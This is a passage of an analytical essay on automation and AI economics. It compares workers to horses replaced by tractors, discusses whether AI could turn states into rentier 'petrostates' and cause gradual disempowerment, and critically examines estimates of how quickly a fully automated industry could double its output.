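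Ford eventually lost its market for the B-24 to a better aircraft. In September 1944, the month it finished its 6,000th B-24, it was planning to make 650 a month. The government then cut its orders drastically because the war against Japan needed the more advanced B-29, which other plants would build. Willow Run's last bomber left the line in June 1945. Denain and Rivière find that wartime production generally followed the same pattern, growing rapidly for years and then falling sharply as soon as the demand disappeared. Robots that could replace workers would have buyers in peacetime, so demand should last longer than it did for bombers. But a factory that could make only an outdated model might lose its customers just as suddenly.

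## The replacement of horses, and states that live on oil

In 1917 Ford launched the Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor, which helped to replace horses on American farms. The number of horses and mules on those farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), and by 1960 fewer than 3 million remained. Writers on AI use the horse to ask what happens to people once machines can do all their work. They usually compare governments that no longer need their people's taxes to states that live on oil revenue.

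### How engines replaced the horse

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines made horses more useful. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a forum post, gives canals as an early example. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on water as on a road, so some people expected canals to need far fewer horses, but cheap transport led people to ship much more. Railways wiped out the coaches that competed with them directly, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to an article quoted by Equitable Growth.

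The internal combustion engine could make the short trips too. Olmstead and Rhode report that the number of American horses living off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Farms changed more slowly, because early tractors were huge and could plough but couldn't work between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 could do both, and from 1932 rubber tyres made tractors much better at hauling loads.

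| Year | Tractors' share of pulling power on US farms | Farms with horses or mules |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 11% | About 93% |
| 1930 | 40% | 80% |
| 1940 | 65% | 72% |
| 1950 | 88% | 54% |
| 1960 | 97% | 31% (1959) |

In 1940 tractors supplied most farm power, but more than half of farms still had animals and no tractor. People could likewise keep their jobs in most workplaces long after machines have taken over most of the work.

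Growing demand didn't protect horses from replacement this time, because tractors supplied all of the more than fourfold increase in total pulling power on American farms between 1910 and 1960. Farmers often kept their old animals, and federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, so much of the decline must have come from breeding fewer foals.

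### Leontief's warning

Wassily Leontief, the Nobel laureate who invented the input-output tables behind Binder's growth estimate, thought machines could replace human workers as tractors had replaced horses. In a 1983 chapter that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, he argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that people would become less important in production. He compared cutting wages to cutting a horse's ration of oats, which might delay its replacement for a while. But tractors would keep improving, and a horse can't live on less and less food.

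Unemployment in the United States had passed 10% the year before, and Leontief seemed to be right. It has generally been much lower since, and most economists now reject the comparison between workers and horses. But people who predicted in 1830 that horses would be replaced were also wrong for about 80 years. Leontief's failed forecast shows that the computers of the 1980s could replace people only in some tasks, as railways could with horses, but it is weak evidence about AI that can do any job.

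### When comparative advantage stops helping

Economists who are more optimistic about work often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do the task for which it gives up the least other work, even if one of them is better at everything. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued in 2015 that comparative advantage would leave most workers with useful tasks even if machines became far more capable.

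In an example from *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles of freight a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. A farmer who has both should therefore plough with the horse, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

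The horse is worth at most those 10 ton-miles. Suppose haulage pays 10 cents a ton-mile, so the horse brings in a dollar a day. If its upkeep is 60 cents a day, the farmer keeps it. If competition from lorries then halves the price of haulage, the horse brings in 50 cents a day and the farmer is better off without it, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

Wages could therefore fall below the cost of living while work remains available. Someone with a pension or savings could still take a job at that wage, but someone with no other means of support could not survive on it.

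The post also addresses the argument that AI would make everything cheaper. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it, but horses still lost their work. Its author suspects that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter and the farmer's time, mattered more. Olmstead and Rhode's figures support this. Officials estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 760 million hours a year in animal care, compared with 940 million hours in field work.

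Horses did not have to compete with tractors for hay, and the land that grew feed for horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. People might be worse off in this respect, because AI and robots would need land, energy and metals that people also need. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this competition could make necessities unaffordable even while total output grows.

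In the discussion below the post, its author sketches a model of how far wages might fall. Output comes partly from people using tools and partly from robots working alone:

$$Y = A_h L^{2/3} K_h^{1/3} + A_r K_r$$

Here $L$ is the number of workers, $K_h$ their tools and $K_r$ the robots, while $A_h$ and $A_r$ measure how productive each kind of production is. Owners put their money wherever it earns the most, so better robots leave workers with fewer tools. The wage is then proportional to

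$$A_h^{3/2} A_r^{-1/2}.$$

Technology that helps people work ($A_h$) could protect wages for a long time, but only if it keeps growing at least a third as fast as $A_r$. If $A_h$ grows by 2% a year and $A_r$ by 10%, wages fall by nearly 2% a year and halve in about 39 years.

The model assumes that goods made by people and by robots are interchangeable, so it leaves out work that customers want a person to do. Horses have kept some work of this kind, in racing and pony rides. By 1999 the number of horses in the United States had recovered to 5.3 million, almost all kept for recreation. People might do better, since they value each other's company highly, but customers would still need a source of income to pay for it.

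### Property and votes

Leontief (1979) wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and added that in a democracy they can vote. Four years later he joked that if horses could have voted, Congress might have put the 20 million unemployed ones out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. His serious proposal was to share the remaining work through shorter hours, longer schooling and earlier retirement, and to supplement incomes with payments from outside the labour market.

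People can also own the machines. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) argues that people need not share the horse's fate because they can own property and vote. Freeman (2018) proposed spreading ownership more widely so that workers would share in the gains from robots.

Ownership would help a great deal, but owners can get richer and still lose influence. Suppose households own half of all capital and spend part of their income, so their wealth doubles every two years. The companies and governments that own the rest reinvest nearly everything and double theirs every year. After ten years the households are 32 times as rich, but their share of capital has fallen from 50% to 3%. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs.

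A harder objection is that people's property rights and votes may themselves depend on their work being needed. Property rights are worth something only if a state enforces them, and votes matter only if the people with power accept the result. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that democratic institutions rest partly on the mutual dependence of owners and workers. If AI and robots ended that dependence, the elite would have no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

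Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most no longer work, yet they are a powerful group of voters in many democracies. But they live alongside workers whom the state needs, and no country has ever had an electorate made up entirely of people it did not need.

### What oil states show

Political scientists call a country that gets most of its income from a natural resource a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. But a ruler with oil wells can pay the army and the elite directly and ask little of anyone else. Binder writes that "full automation could make every state a petrostate".

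Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, build a longer argument on the same comparison. They say powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. AI that replaces labour would remove the financial reason. Like oil, it would take enormous investment to exploit, and a few companies and states would control it. Governments would then gain nothing from making their people more productive. For example, parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to fund schools.

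Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one attributed to oil. Oil runs out, which gives even an autocrat some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI would keep improving. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials, and AI might replace them too.

The evidence from oil is mixed. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known success, has an oil fund of over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. But the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a competent bureaucracy and little corruption, long before it found oil.

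Autocracies also differ widely. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had long-ruling autocrats and similar oil and gas income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone from an autocrat with advanced AI, because surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless, and a ruler who no longer feared one could take the welfare away.

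Some researchers find no resource curse. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argued in 2008 that earlier studies had mostly measured resource exports as a share of the economy. This share is high wherever little else is produced, so a weak economy may cause dependence on resources rather than result from it. When they measured the value of resources in the ground instead, countries with more of them tended to grow faster. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, some of them back to the nineteenth century, and found that rising resource income did not make governments more authoritarian.

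Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the profits that foreign oil companies had been keeping. After that, oil-rich autocracies were less likely to become democracies. These studies make it plausible that oil helps autocrats stay in power, but they give much weaker support to the idea that oil turns established democracies into autocracies.

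Andersen and Ross's point about profits also matters for AI, because private companies would receive most of the income at first. A government that taxed them would depend on a handful of firms instead of on its citizens. Those firms could use their position to influence the government, which is a different problem from a ruler owning the oil wells.

Norway also offers only limited reassurance, because oil supplies about 30% of its government's revenue and the state still needs a working population for most of the rest. No oil state has been able to do without its people entirely, so these cases don't show what would happen if a government could. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse*, which uses both Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as examples, objects that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference.

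### From abundance to a gradual loss of influence

Binder is the most hopeful of these writers about what automated industry could provide. He thinks that within a decade or so of full automation, everyone could live as well as a wealthy American does today. The same machines could build houses and hospitals or make weapons, and he expects politics rather than physical limits to decide what they produce.

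Drago and Laine describe a bleaker default, in which companies stop hiring, governments cut public services, and most people rely on charity or can't support themselves. Companies could keep trading land, energy and computing power with each other without selling much to ordinary consumers. They think the outcome depends on whether institutions strong enough to share the income exist beforehand, and on whether people remain central to the economy.

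Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control gradually. They separate explicit influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence people have because society can't run without them. For example, officials interpret the law, soldiers can refuse orders, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. Businesses and governments would replace these people with AI one at a time, because any that didn't would fall behind their competitors. Even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked, people could end up with little say over how society is run.

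Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would move the problem from the economy to the state, because a government that pays its citizens' incomes gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. They therefore think people would have to keep their influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for this.

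*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a weakness, because a slow change gives voters time to react. Millions of people who lost their jobs could still vote, and might use their votes to slow AI down or to claim a share of the profits. Competition between countries would make either harder.

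Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A steep rise in the corporate share would be a warning, although a few years of high profits could also cause such a rise. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. This might reveal that people were losing influence while they still had their jobs and the government still needed their taxes.

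## How fast a fully automated industry could grow

Binder's hope that everyone could live like a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation depends on how quickly factories could copy themselves. No economy has ever had factories that do this, so he and Forethought both estimate the rate from what today's factories produce. Both conclude that an automated industry could at first double about once a year. Forethought credits Binder and another researcher with suggesting one of its two methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

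### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, predicts that physical production will speed up in three stages. First AI systems direct human workers, then robots replace those workers, and eventually atomic-scale machines do much of the building. These machines would be the fastest because small things take less time to build. Bacteria, for example, multiply faster than animals, and a small object has more surface area relative to its weight for absorbing materials.

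Davidson and Hadshar guess that having AI direct human workers would by itself raise physical output about tenfold, and Forethought's summary says this could happen within a few years. Good advice would make each worker about twice as productive, better planning would make firms three times as productive, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten.

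The factor of three for firms is probably too high. It assumes that AI could bring every firm up to the level of today's best, but a firm can also do well because of its location or the prices it charges. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the detailed calculations behind his article. In the American data it uses, a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average plant. It attributes only about a third of this gap to things AI could plausibly improve, such as management, which would make the factor about 1.2.

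The extra workers would also have to share the existing machines. If labour has an exponent of 2/3 in production, as in the industrial economy described earlier, quadrupling labour raises output only 2.5-fold. The total gain would then be about threefold.

### Two estimates of the first doubling time

Forethought measures the speed of the industrial explosion, once robots can do all physical work, by how long the number of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years. To estimate how short the doubling time could become with today's machines and plentiful AI, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value of American factories with what they produce. In 2022 manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. The note gives both figures in billions, but this must be a mistake, because all private plant and equipment in the United States is worth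 about $27 trillion according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

If factories made nothing but more factories and machinery, they would need 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years, to produce as much capital as they started with. They could do better by putting each new machine to work at once. Growth would then be 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, compounded continuously, and the doubling time would be

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.48} \approx 1.4 \text{ years}.$$

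The note's summary table inverts the ratio, giving output divided by capital, which would mean that more productive factories took longer to double. The worked figures in the appendix use the correct ratio, capital divided by output.

This calculation leaves out wear. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, growth would fall to 0.38 a year and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. Davidson and Hadshar also adjust for robots, which should be cheaper than people when wages are roughly half the cost of making physical capital, and for automated factories, which could run all night. They think superhuman management might cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, which brings their estimate down to a year or less. The estimate depends heavily on this last adjustment, but data on productivity gaps between plants give it little support.

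Davidson and Hadshar also work out how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive as the average person would do six times as much, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would repay that in five months. (The summary table inverts this ratio too.)

A doubling time of five months is too short, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If manufacturers normally spread that cost over ten years of production, but the number of robots had to double in one year, the robots made that year would have to cover the factory's entire cost. Each robot's share of it would be ten times larger. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace the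 engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

The payback calculation also relies on a wage of $40,000, which employers pay because workers are scarce. Robots that multiplied every year would end that scarcity. An extra hour of work would then be worth less, and each robot would take longer to earn back its cost. The payback period is therefore better evidence of demand for the first robots than of how fast robots could multiply. Forethought itself gives this method less weight, and its conclusions are less definite than "about a year" suggests, since it ends the same appendix by estimating that the first doubling times would be "on the order of a few years".

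### Learning curves and the limits of biology

Robots would multiply faster as they got cheaper to make. If the cost halves, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Forethought's range for this, based on other industries, is one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose the first doubling takes one year and costs halve after every $n$ doublings. After $k$ doublings, the next one takes

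$$T_k = 2^{-k/n} \text{ years}.$$

| Doublings needed to halve the cost ($n$) | Total time for infinitely many doublings | Growth before robots double weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 52-fold |
| 3 | 4.8 years | 140,000-fold |
| 5 | 7.7 years | 380 million-fold |

This growth is hyperbolic, so it must eventually hit a limit. Davidson and Hadshar ask how fast the number of robots could be doubling by the time the Earth ran out of energy for them. A robot as efficient as a human body would use 100 watts, so 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run 100 trillion robots, about a billion times the number of humanoid robots made so far. When the number of robots reached that level, the doubling time would be a few days with the slowest learning curve in their range, a few hours with the middle one, and less than a second with the fastest.

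A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, and the starting point makes the other two doubling times too short as well. Humanoids are rare today, but an industry that doubles also has to double its power stations and mines, which are already common. World energy use is already about one five-hundredth of that 5% of sunlight, which leaves room for only nine doublings. If the doubling time starts at one year, nine doublings would shorten it to about three and a half months on the slow curve, six and a half weeks on the middle one and 17 hours on the fast one. To reach weekly doubling, costs would have to halve after about every one and a half doublings, which is near the fast end of Forethought's range. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other type of capital might get cheaper more slowly than robots and slow the growth of the whole industry.

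Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate the ultimate limit on how fast a robot population could grow. Some bacteria populations double in hours, but bacteria may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days in the best conditions. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks.

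These animals have very low closure. A fruit fly gets its sugars and proteins ready-made from fruit and yeast, whereas an automated industry would have to start from ore and sunlight. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's note suggested duckweed, a small floating plant, in reply to the objection that solar panels take too long to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Duckweed is a better example because it lives on light, air, water and dissolved minerals, and it can double in a few days. But a robot industry would need to make furnaces, motors and chips, while duckweed only has to make more of itself.

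Shrinking machines might speed them up well before they reached the atomic scale. A reader of Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that most industrial processes run about five times as fast when all the equipment is a fifth of the size, which would let a miniature machine shop double in around five weeks. He names ovens and electric motors as exceptions. The small machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones, but he thinks most could keep copying themselves while a few did this.

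### Von Neumann's growth model

Forethought's estimates treat factories or robots as a single product. A real industry needs steel, motors, electricity and many other inputs in the right proportions, and it can grow only as fast as it can expand all of them together. In the 1930s, John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest growth such an economy can sustain.

Suppose an economy has only two products, machines and materials. Making a machine uses up 0.3 machines, through wear, and 0.4 units of materials. Making a unit of materials uses up 0.2 machines and 0.1 units of materials. An economy that starts with one of each can make two of each in a period, because this uses exactly what it has:

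$$2(0.3) + 2(0.2) = 1 \text{ machine}, \qquad 2(0.4) + 2(0.1) = 1 \text{ unit of materials}.$$

It can then turn two of each into four, and four into eight. To find this growth rate for any number of products, put the inputs for each product in the columns of a matrix $A$ and look for a mix of products $\mathbf{x}$ that satisfies

$$\gamma A\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{x}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the factor by which the economy grows each period. In the example $\gamma$ is 2, and the right mix is equal amounts of machines and materials. An economy that starts with the wrong mix, such as two machines and one unit of materials, can still make only two of each, because the materials run out while half the machines stand idle.

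Suppose each product also takes a quarter of a worker's time. One worker is enough for the first doubling, but the second takes two workers and the third takes four. In this simplest form of the fixed-factor problem, if the workforce grows by 1% per period, output can grow by only 1%, however many machines there are.

If robots replaced workers, population would no longer limit growth, but the economy would need more machines. If it needs an extra 0.05 machines for each product, it can grow by 77% per period, compared with 100% if labour were free. Open Philanthropy reports similar behaviour in a wide range of growth models. Economists designed these models to explain the steady growth of recent times, but they typically predict explosive growth when capital can substitute very effectively for labour.

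### Binder's estimate from American industry

Binder uses the same method on the American economy. His data come from the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Since real machines last for years, his equation separates what production uses up from the equipment it needs to have in place:

$$\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{x} + D\mathbf{x} + gB\mathbf{x}$$

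Here $\mathbf{x}$ lists the yearly output of each industry. $A$ gives the materials, power and services used to produce each dollar of output, and $D$ gives the replacements for capital that wears out in the process. $B$ gives the buildings and equipment each industry needs to produce a dollar of output per year. The growth rate $g$ is the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together if the economy reinvests everything.

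He then adds one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 in his central case. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The table converts the growth rates in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* to doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

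| Assumption | Usual working hours | Day and night, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fuel become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New equipment waits 1 month and new buildings 6 months before use | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

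Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. In the article, he summarises the results as the economy doubling roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. He also says that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out the delays, since halving the growth rate in the fourth row of the middle column would give a doubling time of about 28 months.

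The result doesn't depend much on American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD countries and found broadly similar growth rates. The result also doesn't require new inventions. This makes it more informative than Forethought's estimate, which gets down to a year only if management improves.

In Part 1 of the study, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time in the middle column from 0.9 years to 1.5, although the article says that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. Computing could easily cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, because he takes his figure from an estimate of the human brain's computing power with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

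The economy that doubles each year would also produce a very different mix of goods from today's. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today but 17% of the fastest-growing mix. Construction rises from 5% to 20%, and consumer goods almost disappear. For the first few years, then, doubling output would mean many more cranes and steel mills but few extra goods in the shops.

### The first years would be slower

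Today's economy resembles the example with too many machines and too little material, but its excess is in shops, offices and houses. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest route from the present mix of industries to the fastest-growing one, without letting consumption fall. Binder tracks energy production because everything else needs energy, and the energy industry is the slowest of the essential industries to expand.

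| Years until energy production reaches | Twice today's | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual working hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Day and night, half-year delay, at most half of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 | – |

Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes so little of them compared with what fast growth would need. Power stations take longer because they are expensive and the economy already has many. Demolishing unneeded buildings for their materials would save only a few months, because most of the surplus is housing, which people live in and which is poorly suited to use as factories.

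Investors might start with a small separate industry. In a simpler model in Part 2, total output doubles in about five years if they put 13% of national output into an automated sector every year, and in about twelve if they put in only 0.1%. The delay is only about seven years because the smaller sector can make up the 130-fold difference in about seven doublings. But the model assumes that the automated sector can reproduce itself at any size. A year's investment of 0.1% of American output would be roughly $30 billion, enough for one or two advanced chip factories and little else, so a sector that small would have to buy most of its parts from outside.

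Later growth could be faster than one doubling a year. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that an automated industry could double every four to eight months if it can choose different production methods, including old ones. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Older methods help because manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less capital per ton, which would be an advantage with cheap robot labour. On Binder's figures, the economy's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947.

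Construction delays would take back some of these gains. If capital produces new capital at a rate $a$ per year, and each new machine waits $L$ years before it starts work, growth satisfies

$$g = a e^{-gL}.$$

With $a$ equal to 1 and a six-month delay, capital doubles in about 12 months. If capital were twice as productive, it would double in about seven months. Without the delay, the same change would cut the doubling time from eight months to four. Binder's faster estimates also assume that AI removes all the time factories now spend waiting for permits, which is as much a political assumption as a technical one.

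### Whether AI could do all the physical work

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post sharing an interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, and Binder partly concedes it. He writes in Part 1 that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He says they may be right, but calls that prediction a claim about technology rather than economics.

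Binder expects full automation because he thinks the machines need less skill than people suppose. He argues that growth depends on construction, machining and assembly, so it doesn't matter if AI never replaces doctors or babysitters. He also argues that robots don't need perfect hands, since amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Those amputees still have human eyesight, balance and judgement, so the example supports his view that control is the harder problem but doesn't show that AI will solve it.

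AI might also learn to do the work but need too much computing power to do it cheaply. In a reply to a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agrees that growth could be much slower if computing cost a thousand times more than he assumes. He expects the slowdown to be short-lived, because the cost of running AI of a given ability keeps falling.

### Tasks and parts that hold out

A few tasks might resist automation long after the rest. Binder gives the example of people still doing one task in 20, which would let industry grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. Twenty-fold growth is a little over four doublings, so at 1.2 years per doubling they would have about five years. If people still had to do one task in five, labour would run short after fivefold growth, in less than three years.

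Parts could limit growth more than tasks do. One reader of Part 1 thought the most advanced chips would probably be the main bottleneck, since it would be hard to double their production every year with current technology. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that manufacturers could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. The reader was not persuaded and asked whether any amount of money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly.

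The reader has a point, because input-output tables measure everything in dollars. A part that costs little can still stop production if only one company knows how to make the equipment for it, and the tables would not show this. Binder admits he could be missing such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Another commenter suggested a partial solution, using older types of chip that don't need the most advanced printing machines. Whether that works depends on how much computing power the robots need.

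### Energy and minerals

Oil is the resource most likely to run out. By Binder's estimate, building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what is left. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so the industry would need other sources of power. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage at the costs projected for 2030, the doubling time in the middle column rises from 0.9 years to 1.5, before accounting for delays or consumption. With nuclear power, it rises to 1.4 years. Both are longer than the 1.0 years in the table's row for expensive mining and fuel, so the later rows understate the doubling time of an economy that gives up fossil fuels. If construction delays slowed a solar economy in the same proportion, it would double in about 1.8 years.

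Even that may be too fast, because four hours of storage isn't enough to supply solar power through the night. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed this out, and Binder agreed.

Solar panels also have to produce the energy needed to make more of them. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, so it recovers that energy in ten days. Today's large solar installations take about a year. An economy that runs entirely on them therefore can't double in less than about eight months, even if everything else takes no energy. Binder sketches a much lighter system with thin panels that last only one year. Allowing for factories and delays, he estimates that it could double in ten days to a month. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody has yet produced on a large scale. He also thinks that robots and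 chips could be harder to speed up than energy because their supply chains are longer.

Minerals are less of a problem. Copper is the most instructive case because miners have already used up much of the rich ore. The ore they mined in 1900 was about 2% copper, and today's is around 0.5%. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to use ore of roughly 0.15%, which means digging and crushing 3.3 times as much rock for each ton of metal. Below about 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium, which is far more abundant, long before ore became that poor. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

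Mining is also such a small part of the economy that higher mining costs would barely slow growth. If mining copper and three similar metals took ten times as much capital, Binder's growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. Rarer metals could be a bigger problem. A reader calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, and electronics needs some gold. But much of today's gold goes into jewellery and bank vaults, and people would use less of it if prices rose.

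### Regulation and demand

Binder accepts that government regulation would slow this growth but doubts that any country could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industry, since a two-year lead in an economy that doubles annually means four times the production. The same pressure would discourage countries from consuming too much. Forethought's introduction to its interview with Binder lists this topic as why competition makes low growth unstable.

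Binder's argument is most convincing once many countries can build everything an automated industry needs. Until then, a permissive country would still have to import chips and the equipment to make them, and the few governments that control those supplies could block the sales. He notes that an agreement between the United States and China would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. That would be difficult, but much easier while only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips.

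A reader of Part 1 asked who would buy all this output, and who would want a new car every other day. Another reader answered that growth needn't depend on consumers, since whoever controlled the factories could use the output in an arms race or to remake the world to suit an ideology. The first reader replied that these were special scenarios, not what people usually mean by economic growth.

Ordinary demand looks sufficient to absorb the first several doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. People would also want things that most of them can't afford now, such as custom-built houses and round-the-clock care, though wages might not provide the money to buy all this. After those doublings, people might reasonably prefer more leisure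 or unspoilt land to further growth, unless military competition left them little choice.
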